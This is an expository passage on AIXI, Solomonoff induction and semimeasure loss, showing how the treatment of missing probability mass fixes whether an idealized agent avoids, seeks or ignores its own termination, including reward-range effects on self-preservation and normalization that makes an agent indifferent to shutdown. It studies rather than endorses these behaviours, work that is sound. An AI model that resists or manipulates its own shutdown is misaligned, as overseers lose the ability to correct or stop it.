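# How missing probability mass in an agent's world model shapes its attitude to termination

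## Agents whose predictions do not add up to one

In the theory of idealized learning agents, missing probability mass is the amount by which an agent's probabilities for its next observation fall short of one. The best-known agent with such a shortfall is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a mathematical model of general intelligence. AIXI has unlimited computing power, starts out knowing almost nothing about its surroundings, and picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward. It predicts by weighing computer programs against one another, and some of those programs eventually stop producing output. Their share of the probability then belongs to no observation. One can read that share as the chance that the agent's existence ends. Under that reading, the rule for handling the missing probability determines whether the agent avoids termination, seeks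 it or ignores it.

### The loop of action and percept

Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn from reward by trial and error. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes the general problem as a loop. At time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Then step t + 1 begins. For a robot, the actions are motor commands, the observations come from cameras and other sensors, and the reward may come from a human supervisor.

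The history, written h, is the sequence of actions taken and percepts received so far. A policy assigns an action to every possible history. For every history h and new action a, an environment ν gives the probability ν(e | h,a) that the next percept is e. In the theory of AIXI, this probability can depend on the whole history, whereas most work on reinforcement learning assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant to what follows.

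AIXI still assumes that agent and environment are separate and interact only through actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mention the usual comparison with someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons from outside. AIXI's hypotheses describe a stream of percepts and don't identify any part of the world as the agent's own hardware, so they can represent the agent's termination only as something that happens in that stream.

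Rewards far in the future count for less. A discount γₜ, never negative, multiplies the reward at step t, and the discounts have a finite sum, so that an endless run of rewards still has a finite total. Write Γₜ for all the discount still to come:

Γₜ = γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂ + …

With the common geometric discount, γₜ = γᵗ for some constant γ below 1, the sum from t onward, Γₜ, is γᵗ/(1 − γ). *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives Γₜ as a sum from 1 to t, but its formula for value requires Γₜ = γₜ + Γₜ₊₁, which only the sum from t onward satisfies.

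The value of a policy, after history h and action a, is the expected discounted reward from that point on, divided by Γₜ. For an environment whose probabilities add up to one,

V(h,a) = (1/Γₜ) · Σₑ ν(e | h,a) · [γₜ r + Γₜ₊₁ V(hae)]

where r is the reward inside the percept e, and V(hae) is the value once a and e have joined the history and the policy carries on from there. The division by Γₜ turns a total into a weighted average: a reward of 1 at every step, for ever, gives a value of exactly 1. To find the best policy, one averages over percepts and takes the maximum over actions, alternately, all the way out to the horizon. Leike keeps rewards between 0 and 1. As long as the probabilities add up to one, this choice of scale is harmless, since adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, leaves the best policy as it was.

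### Prediction by weighted programs

The formula for V calls for probabilities, and a learning agent does not know the true ones. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to predict without them. Take a universal computer, one that can run any program, and let it read its input one bit at a time and print its output on a tape from which it can erase nothing. Computer scientists call this a monotone Turing machine. Now feed it coin flips. Every so often the flips happen to spell out a working program. Solomonoff's M(x) is the chance that the output begins with the string x. A given program p, |p| bits long, comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), and so

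M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum runs over the programs whose output begins with x. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, spells out a condition that prevents double counting: a program enters the sum only if no shorter beginning of it already suffices to print x.

Suppose that x is the pair 01 repeated five hundred times. A program that prints 01 forever might take 20 bits, in which case it contributes 2^(−20), about one in a million, to M(x). A program that lists all thousand digits needs at least a thousand bits, so it contributes at most 2^(−1000). The probability that the next symbol is 0 is M(x0)/M(x). Programs whose output conflicts with x add nothing to either term, and the shortest of the remaining programs largely determine the prediction.

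*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains that the method's predictions converge to the true ones with probability one if the data come from any source whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The method also learns fast. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a bound showing that if a predictor that knows the true source makes E errors, Solomonoff's makes at most E plus a term of order √E. However, nobody can compute M. One can run all programs side by side and add 2^(−|p|) whenever a program p finishes printing x. The running total climbs toward M(x), but nobody can tell at any point how much is still to come.

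AIXI uses an interactive version of the same mixture. Each hypothesis is now an environment, a program that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts, and that has to print eₜ before it reads any action later than aₜ. The universal mixture ξ adds them up:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

The double bar means "given that the agent takes these actions", and the weight w(ν) is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest description of ν. As percepts arrive, each hypothesis gains or loses weight according to how probable it made them. AIXI is the policy with the highest value when ξ replaces ν in the formula for V. It therefore gets its beliefs from Solomonoff's prediction and chooses its actions by exhaustive planning. No computer can run AIXI. According to Leike's thesis, no program can even converge to exact AIXI given unlimited time, although programs can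 converge to policies whose value is arbitrarily close to the best.

### Where the mass goes

Consider a program that has printed x so far. It may go on to print another symbol. It may halt. Or, as Chedid also notes, it may run on for ever and print nothing more. A program that halts or runs on in silence counts toward M(x), but it counts toward neither M(x0) nor M(x1). Hence

M(x0) + M(x1) ≤ M(x)

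and the difference is the probability of all the coin flips that lead to x and then to no further output.

According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a machine running on coin flips loses no probability mass exactly when, with probability one, it keeps writing for ever. It can fail to do so by halting or by entering a loop in which it writes nothing further. The loss is often mistakenly blamed on "non-halting" programs. But a program that prints three percepts and then halts loses mass, while one that prints percepts for ever loses none, and only a program that never halts can predict an endless history.

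Silent programs can't simply be thrown out, because recognizing one requires knowing its entire future. Leike and Hutter use a family of programs in one of their proofs that illustrates the problem. Program number n prints n + 1 ones and a zero, then begins an endless series of searches, printing another zero each time a search succeeds. The searches might, for example, be for larger and larger inputs on which some piece of software halts. If every search succeeds, the output is infinite. If one fails, the program keeps searching forever and prints nothing more. After a million steps without output, an observer has no general way to tell whether the current search will ever succeed.

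*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) states that no algorithm determines which programs compute full probability measures, so a mixture that includes all of those programs must also include defective ones, whose probabilities add up to less than one. Sterkenburg traces this obstacle to an argument that Hilary Putnam made against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic in 1963. Suppose a computer could list exactly the computable predictors whose probabilities always add up to one. A weighted mixture of those predictors would then also be computable. A computer could therefore generate a sequence by calculating the mixture's prediction at each step and writing down a bit to which the mixture gives a probability of at most one half. Because the sequence is computable, some predictor on the list gets it exactly right, and the mixture should learn to predict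 it. But the mixture never does, since it gives every bit in the sequence a probability of at most one half, so no such list can exist. A computer can, however, list all programs by listing every possible text, without finding out what any of them does. The mixture over this larger class, which includes the defective programs, is itself a member of the class.

A function is limit computable if some procedure can produce guesses that may change but eventually converge on the right answer, even without any signal that they have done so. This is a weaker requirement than computability. M's predictions meet it, but Leike and Hutter prove that, for at least one choice of universal machine, removing from M the contribution of every program with finite output leaves something that does not.

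The missing mass therefore results from a choice, and Sterkenburg doubts that the choice is worthwhile. Since M is uncomputable anyway, we could mix the computable measures directly, without an algorithm to list them, and get a predictor with no missing mass. On this view the defective predictors are "primarily a formal necessity", included to make a weaker kind of computability work. Leike and Hutter are stricter and require an ideal model to be at least limit computable, because an ideal that no ordinary machine can approach is of no use in practice. The disagreement matters for termination. If the defective predictors are only a mathematical device, the amount of missing mass is no evidence about danger in the agent's surroundings, though an agent built on M would still have to treat that mass in some way.

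### Semimeasures and the size of the gap

Such a defective assignment of probabilities is called a semimeasure. It gives every finite string x a number ν(x) such that the empty string gets at most 1 and the one-symbol continuations of any x together get at most ν(x). If both conditions hold with equality throughout, ν is a measure, an ordinary probability assignment. Meulemans and colleagues caution that ν(x) is the probability that the sequence begins with x, whether or not it continues. The probability that x is the complete sequence is ν(x) minus the total probability of its one-symbol continuations. If the empty string gets exactly 1, a semimeasure over endless sequences is thus equivalent to an ordinary probability distribution over finite and endless sequences together.

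For an agent that is about to act, the useful quantity is the share of probability that no percept receives after history h and action a. This is the missing mass:

L(h,a) = 1 − Σₑ ν(e | h,a)

Martin and colleagues define semimeasure loss conditionally, as the probability missing from the predictions of what follows x. Other papers, including Wyeth and Hutter's on value under ignorance, use an unconditional form, ν(x) minus the sum of ν over the continuations of x. The unconditional loss is smaller because it equals the conditional loss multiplied by the probability of reaching x. The literature calls both semimeasure loss, so numbers from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same form.

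The missing mass L(h,a) depends on the action a, so the agent's choice of action affects how much probability is missing. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions, in which action 1 never ends the interaction and action 2 ends it half the time. The missing mass is 0 after action 1 and 1/2 after action 2.

A mixture inherits its gap from its members in the simplest possible way. Let w(ν | h) be the weight of hypothesis ν after history h. These updated weights always add up to one, even though AIXI's starting weights add up to less, because updating divides by their total. The mixture's probability for a percept is the weighted average of the members' probabilities, and so its missing mass is the weighted average of theirs:

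L of the mixture = Σ w(ν | h) · L of ν

A gap in the mixture therefore always comes from some hypothesis, still in the running, under which the history may stop here.

### A quarter of the probability without a percept

An example with two hypotheses shows the difficulty. The possible percepts are A and B, and the agent's actions do not affect them. Hypothesis 1 always predicts A. At every step, Hypothesis 2 assigns probability 1/2 to B and probability 1/2 to the percepts ending permanently. The agent initially gives the two hypotheses equal weight.

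| | Weight | A | B | No percept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mixture | | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Percept A gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and percept B gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The sum is 0.75, so the missing mass is 0.25, all of it from Hypothesis 2. The two ways of measuring the gap give different values at the second step. If B arrives, Hypothesis 1 is refuted and Hypothesis 2 has all the weight, so the missing mass conditional on B is 0.5. The unconditional figure is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, since the history had only a 0.25 chance of beginning with B.

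Suppose the first percept carries reward r(A) and the second r(B). An ordinary expectation multiplies each outcome's reward by its probability and adds up the products, which here gives 0.5 · r(A) + 0.25 · r(B). The remaining 0.25 of the probability has no percept, reward or next step attached to it. Martin and colleagues interpret it as the probability of the agent's death, Solomonoff's own fix rescales the other probabilities until they add up to one, and Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating it as ignorance about what comes next. What should an agent that maximizes expected reward do with the 0.25?

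## Missing mass as a death worth zero reward

The simplest rule keeps the formula for value unchanged. In the example with percepts A and B, the agent takes the ordinary expectation and ignores the remaining 0.25, which gives the same value as assigning it to an outcome with a reward of 0. Leike calls this the recursive value, because the formula for V refers to itself one step later. Rewards that arrive before a history ends count in full, and the time afterwards adds nothing. Martin and colleagues proved that the equivalence with a zero-reward outcome is exact over the agent's whole future, and they worked out how such an agent behaves when one of its actions would end its existence.

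### Death as the absence of a percept

An agent in this theory is just its policy. Apart from the empty history at the start, every history that a policy takes as input ends with a percept. If the environment returns nothing after action aₜ, the policy has no input and the agent can't act again. Martin and colleagues therefore define death at time t as the environment producing no percept eₜ. The probability of death is then the missing mass L(h,a) of the true environment.

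This definition can express any pattern of risk. Suppose a robot has a 1 percent chance of a fatal fall on the stairs and no such chance in the lift. We can describe this with an environment whose missing mass is 0.01 after the action "stairs" and 0 after "lift". Infinitely many other semimeasures have the same missing mass and differ only in the observations and rewards the robot receives while it survives. The definition also implies that an agent that dies at step t gets no reward for its last action, because the reward is part of the percept.

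Most work on reinforcement learning models endings differently. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), in a task with an end, the system eventually enters an absorbing state, which leads only back to itself and gives a reward of 0. Martin and colleagues adapt this to agents that see histories instead of states. Once the agent is in the death state, it receives a death percept, consisting of an observation and a reward r_d, at every step with probability 1, whatever it does. The observation makes no difference because the agent's actions no longer have any effect, but r_d determines how good or bad it is to die because the agent receives it forever.

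The two definitions of death seem to conflict. An environment with a death state could also have missing mass, so an agent in it could apparently die in two ways.

### The equivalent environment

Martin and colleagues remove the conflict by turning one kind of death into the other. Take any environment μ, with or without missing mass, and build a second environment μ′ as follows:

1. Add a death percept to the set of possible percepts, with a reward of exactly 0.
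2. Keep the probability of every ordinary percept as it was in μ.
3. Give the death percept the probability that was missing, L(h,a).
4. Once the death percept has appeared, give it probability 1 at every later step.

The death percept gets exactly the missing probability, so the probabilities in μ′ add up to one after every history. In the example, μ′ gives 0.5 to A, 0.25 to B and 0.25 to the death percept. Martin and colleagues state in Theorem 5 that every policy has the same value in μ′ as in μ after every history that the agent can reach alive.

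To prove that the values in μ and μ′ are equal, we write each value as a sum over future steps k and over all percept sequences through step k. Each sequence contributes its probability times the discounted reward at step k. A sequence without a death percept has the same probability and reward in both environments, so it contributes the same amount to both values. If a sequence in μ′ contains a death percept, its percept at step k is also the death percept, since that percept never stops once it has begun. Its reward at step k is therefore 0, and it contributes nothing. Without these zero terms, the sum for μ′ is the formula for the value in μ.

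The size of the effect depends on how the gap changes over time. Suppose A and B both give a reward of 1, and the discount at step t is 2^(−t), so that the discounts add up to 1. Hypothesis 1 gives a reward of 1 at every step, so its value is 1. Under Hypothesis 2, the history is still running at step t with probability 2^(−t), so its value is the sum of 2^(−t) · 2^(−t), or 1/3. With equal weights, the mixture has a value of 2/3. A quarter of the probability is missing at the first step, but the agent loses a third of the value because Hypothesis 2 loses half of its remaining probability at every step. If A and B both give a reward of −1 instead, the missing mass raises the mixture's value from −1 to −2/3.

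Wyeth and Hutter describe the same result in terms of total reward. When an agent enters a death state with zero reward, the interaction in effect ends, and the agent's total is the sum of the discounted rewards it has received so far.

Martin and colleagues conclude from the theorem that an agent that models its environment with semimeasures behaves as if death had a reward of 0, although that number appears nowhere in its definition. Such an agent can also plan around its death without any explicit representation of death. They add that the agreement between two different formalisms should make us more confident that both capture something general about death. This last inference is weak, because the formalisms agree only when the death reward is set to 0, as it is in the construction. The theorem is better understood as a translation between the formalisms, which shows what an agent in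 effect assumes when it leaves missing mass out of its sum.

### What the sign of the rewards settles

Martin and colleagues apply this to AIμ, an agent that knows the true environment μ from the start and maximizes value in it. AIμ is a simpler case than AIXI, which can only estimate the risk and may estimate it wrongly.

Lemma 6 covers the case where all the probability is missing after an action, L(h,a) = 1. Every percept then has probability 0. Each term in the value formula is multiplied by one of these probabilities, so the action's value is exactly 0 for any policy and any rewards.

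Two theorems follow almost immediately. Both use the general assumption that, after every history, at least one action has a nonzero value. If every action had value 0, the agent would have no reason to choose one over another.

If rewards are bounded and never negative, AIμ does not take an action that leads to certain immediate death (Theorem 7). By assumption, some action has a nonzero value. Because rewards are never negative, that value must be positive, so it exceeds the fatal action's value of 0.

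By Theorem 8, if rewards are bounded and always negative, AIμ takes a fatal action whenever one exists. A fatal action has value 0. Any other action has a value below 0, because it leaves some chance of a further percept, which brings a negative reward.

Martin and colleagues sometimes describe the second case as one where rewards lie between −1 and 0, but the proof works only if they are strictly negative. If some action led to a reward of 0 forever, surviving would be worth as much as dying, and AIμ could choose either.

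The theorems don't cover death that is likely but uncertain, or certain but a step away. Suppose that one action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a situation in which every further action is fatal, while another gives a reward of 0.1 at every step forever. With discounts of 2^(−t), the first is worth 0.5 and the second 0.1. AIμ takes the first, even though its rewards are never negative and it knows that its next action will be fatal. This is consistent with Theorem 7, because the chosen action still yields a percept, and a step later every action is worth 0, a case the general assumption excludes.

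### Adding a constant to every reward

The two theorems together imply that an agent whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 avoids certain death, but seeks it if 2 is subtracted from every reward, even though every comparison between rewards stays the same. Such a shift can't change the best policy when probabilities sum to one. The derivation shows why it can when they sum to less than one.

For a policy π, let S(k) be the probability that percepts are still arriving at step k. The value adds up, over all future steps, the discounted reward at each step times the probability of the percepts that lead there. If every reward rises by c, the reward at step k rises by c on every sequence that gets that far, and those sequences have a total probability of S(k). The value therefore increases by c · D(π), where

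D(π) = (1/Γₜ) · [γₜ S(t) + γₜ₊₁ S(t+1) + γₜ₊₂ S(t+2) + …]

D(π) is the policy's expected survival time, with later steps discounted, as a share of all the discount still to come. Under a measure S(k) is 1 at every step, so D(π) is 1 for every policy. All values rise by the same c, and their order stays the same. Under a semimeasure D(π) depends on how much risk the policy takes. For two policies π and π′, the shift changes the difference between their values by

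c · [D(π) − D(π′)]

Adding a constant c to every reward favours the policy that survives longer if c is positive and the one that ends sooner if c is negative. If c is large enough in magnitude, this effect outweighs any fixed difference in what the two policies earn under the original rewards.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, on the other hand, does not change the agent's behaviour, because it multiplies every value by that number and leaves the value of death at 0. Martin and colleagues write that behaviour can change under "positive linear transformations" of the reward, but any such change comes from the added constant.

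By the same algebra, if the death reward were r_d instead of 0, the value of a policy would be V(π) + r_d · (1 − D(π)), since the time after death makes up the remaining share. Adding c to all the living agent's rewards while keeping the death reward at 0 therefore ranks policies the same way as leaving the living agent's rewards alone and setting the death reward to −c. The default reward is the reward per step that a rule implicitly assigns to the time after a history has ended. Under the recursive value, it is 0 on whatever scale the designer chose.

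Because death is worth zero reward, it is the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best when they lie between −1 and 0. Martin and colleagues conclude that the reward range sets the strength of a universal agent's drive to preserve itself, and they consider using it to make an agent end itself once it becomes dangerous. To shift the rewards without changing the agent's attitude to death, a designer would have to add an explicit death state and shift its reward along with the others.

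Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same problem wherever tasks can end, even without semimeasures. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) studies a method that subtracts the average reward from every reward to speed up learning. In a problem that never ends, adding c to all rewards raises every value by c/(1 − γ), rather than by c, because the paper does not divide values by the total discount. This leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but it can affect how fast a program finds the best one. Naik and colleagues added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to all the rewards in an endless task of admitting jobs to a set of servers. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learned very differently in the five versions, and subtracting the average reward removed the difference.

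They warn against using the method for tasks that end. In their example grid, every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal and the episode stops, so the best policy is to reach the goal as fast as possible. Subtracting the average reward of −1 makes the reward for every step 0, and all policies become equally good. If one extends the example by adding a little more, so that each step gives a positive reward, the best policy is to stay away from the goal forever.

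Sometimes nobody chooses the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies programs that learn from preferences between stretches of behaviour. Such a program may learn a score for how far each action falls short of the best one available, which an engineer then mistakes for a reward. Adding a constant to every score fits the preferences equally well, so the data don't determine the constant. When tasks vary in length, this arbitrary number can determine whether finishing is desirable. One remedy is to extend every finished task with endless steps with reward 0, which fixes the scale. When the training data included those steps, the highest learned score was closer to 0 at every training set size. Like μ′, this remedy replaces an ending whose value depended on the scale with an explicit state whose reward is known.

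### The perilous environment

In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but carries an even chance of death, which ends the interaction. The discount at step t is again 2^(−t). Wyeth and Hutter doubt that missing mass is generally a chance of death, but in this environment it is by definition.

An agent that always chooses action 1 gets 1 at every step, and the discounts add up to 1:

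V(always 1) = 1 · (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 1

An agent that always chooses action 2 receives the percept of step t only if it has survived t risks, which has probability 2^(−t). The discount contributes another factor of 2^(−t):

V(always 2) = 2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

The situation is the same after every step the agent survives, so no mixture of the two actions can beat the better of these policies. The agent chooses the safer action, although action 2 gives twice the reward.

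The result depends on whether death comes before or after the reward within a step. Here the agent gets the 2 only if it survives the risk it has just taken. If the environment instead gave the reward first and ended the interaction afterwards, the agent would need to survive only t − 1 times to get the reward at step t. Always choosing action 2 would then be worth 4/3, and the agent would take the risk every time. With these numbers, the order alone determines what the agent does, so anyone modelling a real hazard has to decide which order is right.

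If we add c to both rewards, the values become 1 + c for the safe policy and (2 + c)/3 for the risky one, because their expected discounted survival times are 1 and 1/3. The two values are equal at c = −1/2.

| Shift c | Action 1 pays | Action 2 pays | Value of always 1 | Value of always 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
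| −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.17 |
| −3 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −0.33 |

At a shift of −0.75, both rewards are still positive, yet the agent accepts an even chance of death at every step. It takes this risk because surviving with action 1 has become worth so little that dying would lose it little. It would still avoid certain death. If the environment had a third action that ended the interaction for certain, Lemma 6 would make that action worth 0, which is less than 0.42. The agent would take the third action only when c falls below −2 and both rewards are negative, as Theorem 8 requires. When c is between −2 and −1/2, the agent risks death but avoids certain death.

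Negative rewards don't always make an agent prefer risk either. Suppose the safe action gives a reward of −0.1, while the risky one gives −2 and ends the interaction half the time. Always choosing the safe action is worth −0.1, and always choosing the risky one is worth −2/3, so the agent prefers small continuing losses to a large loss with a chance of death. Theorem 8 doesn't apply because no action brings certain death.

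### Risk against reward

With geometric discounting, positive rewards and a one-half risk of death, the agent takes the dangerous action only if its reward is more than 1 + 1/(1 − γ) times that of the safe action. In the perilous environment, γ = 1/2, so this threshold is 3, and action 2 gives only twice the safe action's reward. A more patient agent has more future reward to lose, so the threshold rises to 11 for γ = 0.9 and 101 for γ = 0.99.

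Patience also affects how far the rewards must shift before the agent's choice changes. With rewards of 1 + c and 2 + c, the agent switches to the dangerous action when c falls below −γ, or equivalently when the safe reward falls below 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, the safe reward must be below 0.01. In this environment, the more the agent cares about the distant future, the closer this threshold is to zero.

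The risk of death scales down future rewards in much the same way as discounting does. Gao (2021) points out in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* that a discount factor of 0.9 can represent a 10 percent chance of not reaching the next state. In the perilous environment, an agent that chooses action 2 has a 1/2 chance of surviving the step, and the ordinary discount factor is also 1/2. An agent that keeps choosing action 2 therefore weighs its future as if its discount factor were 1/4.

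Gao's lecture notes also work through a textbook problem in which the attitude to endings changes by degrees. A robot moves around a grid of three rows and four columns with one square walled off. It goes where it intends with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1 each. Two of the squares are exits, one worth 1 and the other worth −1, and reaching either ends the task. Every other square gives the same reward, and only this reward differs from case to case:

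- Below −1.6284 per step, the robot generally heads for the nearest exit, even the one worth −1.
- Between −0.4278 and −0.0850, it takes the shortest route to the good exit and accepts the danger of slipping into the bad one.
- At −0.04, it goes the long way round from most of the squares near the bad exit, but still takes a small chance of falling into it.
- Between −0.0221 and 0, it takes no chance at all. Next to the bad exit it steers into a wall, again and again if necessary, until it slips in a harmless direction.
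- Above 0, it avoids both exits, including the one worth 1, because every further step pays.

The exits, the walls and the odds of slipping are the same in all five cases. Changing the reward for an ordinary step, relative to the zero that follows an exit, is enough to make the robot go from rushing into a bad exit to avoiding even a good one.

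## Rescaling the missing mass, or counting only endless histories

The recursive value assigns a reward of 0 to the time after an ending. Solomonoff instead rescaled the predictions to remove the missing mass, so they no longer include the possibility of an ending, and an agent that uses them ignores termination. Hutter's 2005 definition of AIXI with an infinite horizon counts only histories that never end, so even the rewards received before an ending are lost. An agent that follows this definition may give up almost any reward to avoid certain termination.

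### Dividing by what is left

Solomonoff normalization divides the probability of each possible percept by the total probability of all of them:

ν_norm(e | h,a) = ν(e | h,a) / (1 − L(h,a))

The denominator is whatever remains once the missing mass is gone, so the new probabilities add up to one. For strings of bits, one gives the empty string a probability of 1 and builds up longer strings bit by bit:

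M_norm(xb) = M_norm(x) · M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

In the example with two hypotheses, A rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.75 = 2/3, and B rises from 0.25 to 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, so A remains twice as probable as B. In their paper on Solomonoff induction, Leike and Hutter note that normalization always preserves this ratio and that M_norm is never smaller than M. Solomonoff's convergence proof requires only that the predictor never fall below some fixed fraction of the true measure, so the guarantee also holds for M_norm.

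Multiplying the first formula by its denominator shows what the division removes:

ν(e | h,a) = (1 − L(h,a)) · ν_norm(e | h,a)

The first factor is the chance that any percept arrives. The second is the chance that the percept is e, given that one arrives. Normalization keeps the second factor and sets the first to 1.

### Three ways to share out the missing quarter

*Solomonoff normalization* is the best known way of making the probabilities add up, but others give different answers. We can compare them by sampling histories. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) describes how to draw histories from a semimeasure. At each step, we either add a symbol, chosen with that symbol's probability, or stop with whatever probability is missing. Suppose we draw 1,000 histories from the example mixture, in exactly the expected proportions. Hypothesis 1 supplies 500 that read A forever, and Hypothesis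 2 supplies the other 500. Half of Hypothesis 2's histories stop before the first percept, half of the rest stop after one B, and so on, until none is left.

Solomonoff normalization discards the 250 histories that stop immediately. The first percept is A in 500 of the remaining 750 and B in the other 250.

One could instead normalize each hypothesis separately and then mix them. Hypothesis 2 then predicts B with certainty, and with equal weights A and B each get 1/2. In terms of samples, this means replacing each history that stops too early with another draw from the same hypothesis. The result differs because separate normalization ignores the evidence that a percept arrived. A percept was certain under Hypothesis 1 but had only an even chance under Hypothesis 2, so by Bayes' rule Hypothesis 1 should get 2/3 of the weight once a percept has arrived. Separate normalization is also undefined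 for a hypothesis under which the history certainly ends now, because it would divide zero by zero.

The measure mixture, which Leike and Hutter take from a 1983 paper by Péter Gács, keeps only the histories that never end. For a string x, it is the limit of the sum of M(xy) over all continuations y of length n, as n grows without bound. A program that stops after k symbols contributes to no string longer than k, so it drops out of the sum. The remaining weights total less than one, but no more is lost as histories get longer, so dividing by a single constant turns them into probabilities. In the example, only the 500 endless runs of A remain, so A gets probability 1 and B gets 0.

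| Rule | First percepts that count | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalize the mixture | 500 A, 250 B | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Normalize each hypothesis | 500 A, 500 B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Measure mixture | 500 A | 1 | 0 |

If B occurs anyway, the two-hypothesis measure mixture cannot predict what comes next, because it assigned B probability zero. The full mixture over all programs does not have this problem, since for any string, some program prints it and then continues printing forever.

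A scheme called limit normalization links the first rule to the third. It keeps the histories that last at least n steps. In the example, A then has probability 1/(1 + 2^(−n)), which is 2/3 for n = 1, 4/5 for n = 2 and about 0.999 for n = 10. As *Learning Universal Predictors* points out, the drawback is that the probability of a short sequence depends on n, a number unrelated to the sequence.

Wyeth and Hutter see no canonical way to redistribute the missing mass. One reason to prefer Solomonoff's way, M_norm, is that it is limit computable, while the measure mixture is not for at least one universal machine. Sterkenburg replies that anyone content with limit computability might as well mix all the limit-computable measures directly. That mixture would also have no missing mass, but by a version of his own diagonal argument it would not be limit computable. M_norm therefore keeps an advantage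 for those who require that an ordinary computer be able to approximate an ideal predictor in the limit.

### Taking a risk that the model leaves out

In Wyeth and Hutter's perilous environment, the recursive value favours the safe action, which gives a reward of 1, over the dangerous one, which gives 2 but ends the interaction half the time. Normalization raises the probability of the dangerous action's percept from 1/2 to 1, and so

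V_norm(always 2) = 2 · (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2

The safe policy is still worth 1, so the agent chooses the dangerous action at every step. Its model includes that action's higher reward but not its risk of death. In the true environment, the agent receives one percept on average before the interaction ends, and its chance of seeing a tenth is 1 in 1,024. Martin and colleagues call an environment safe if the probability of death is zero after every history. The normalized version of any environment meets this definition, but normalization changes only the description of the environment, not the actual risk of death.

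We can work out what this rule assumes about an ended history. Multiply V_norm(h,a) by 1 − L(h,a) and rearrange:

V_norm(h,a) = (1/Γₜ) · Σₑ ν(e | h,a) · [γₜ r + Γₜ₊₁ V_norm(hae)] + L(h,a) · V_norm(h,a)

The first part of the sum has the same form as the recursive value. The second part gives the missing mass the value V_norm(h,a), which is what the agent expects if it takes action a and carries on. In the example with A and B, the missing 0.25 gets the weighted average reward of the other outcomes, 2/3 · r(A) + 1/3 · r(B).

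The default reward therefore shifts with all the others instead of staying fixed. If we add c to every reward, the policies in the perilous environment are worth 1 + c and 2 + c, so the dangerous one is worth 1 more whatever c is. A designer who normalizes can again choose the scale of rewards freely.

Being indifferent to termination is different from wanting it. Suppose the two actions give nearly the same reward, and the dangerous one still ends the interaction half the time. The table compares always taking the safe action with always taking the dangerous one, using discounts of 2^(−t) as before.

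| Safe reward | Dangerous reward | Choice under recursive value | Choice after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | Safe (1 against 0.37) | Dangerous |
| 1 | 0.9 | Safe (1 against 0.3) | Safe |
| −1 | −0.9 | Dangerous (−0.3 against −1) | Dangerous |
| −1 | −1.1 | Dangerous (−0.37 against −1) | Safe |

The last row shows how the two attitudes differ. With negative rewards, the recursive agent accepts an extra loss of 0.1 at each step for a chance to end. The normalized agent refuses, just as it refuses a loss of 0.1 when rewards are positive. It would give up no reward to prevent its own shutdown, to bring it about, or to avoid an accident.

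The rule looks worse when the agent is uncertain about its environment. Imagine an agent that gives a weight of 0.999 to the hypothesis that pressing a button ends the history at once, and 0.001 to the hypothesis that pressing it brings a reward of 1 at every step for ever. Under both hypotheses, leaving the button alone brings 0.9 at every step. By the recursive value, pressing is worth 0.001. If the mixture is normalized, only the second hypothesis contributes percepts after the press, so pressing is worth 1 and the agent presses, although it gives itself only a one in a thousand chance of surviving. "Indifference" understates the problem, because the agent ignores the fatal hypothesis when it evaluates pressing, the one action that is fatal under it.

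Normalization affects only probability that belongs to no percept, so a normalized agent can respond to a hazard only if the hazard is encoded in the percept sequence. In the equivalent environment μ′ of Martin and colleagues, an explicit death percept takes up the missing mass, so the probabilities already add up to one and normalization changes nothing. The dangerous policy is still worth 2/3 there, and the agent avoids it. Sterkenburg asks why anyone who thinks a sequence might end should not encode that possibility in the sequence, where the theory claims to encode everything else. AIXI's hypotheses include many in which some action leads to endless zero rewards, and a normalized AIXI would still avoid such actions.

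### Why predictors benefit from normalization

The best argument for this rule, which hides danger from the agent, concerns prediction. In some sequences of bits, every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. A child would soon learn to predict the even-numbered bits. Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't show that his predictor would too, because the theorem covers only sequences from a computable source.

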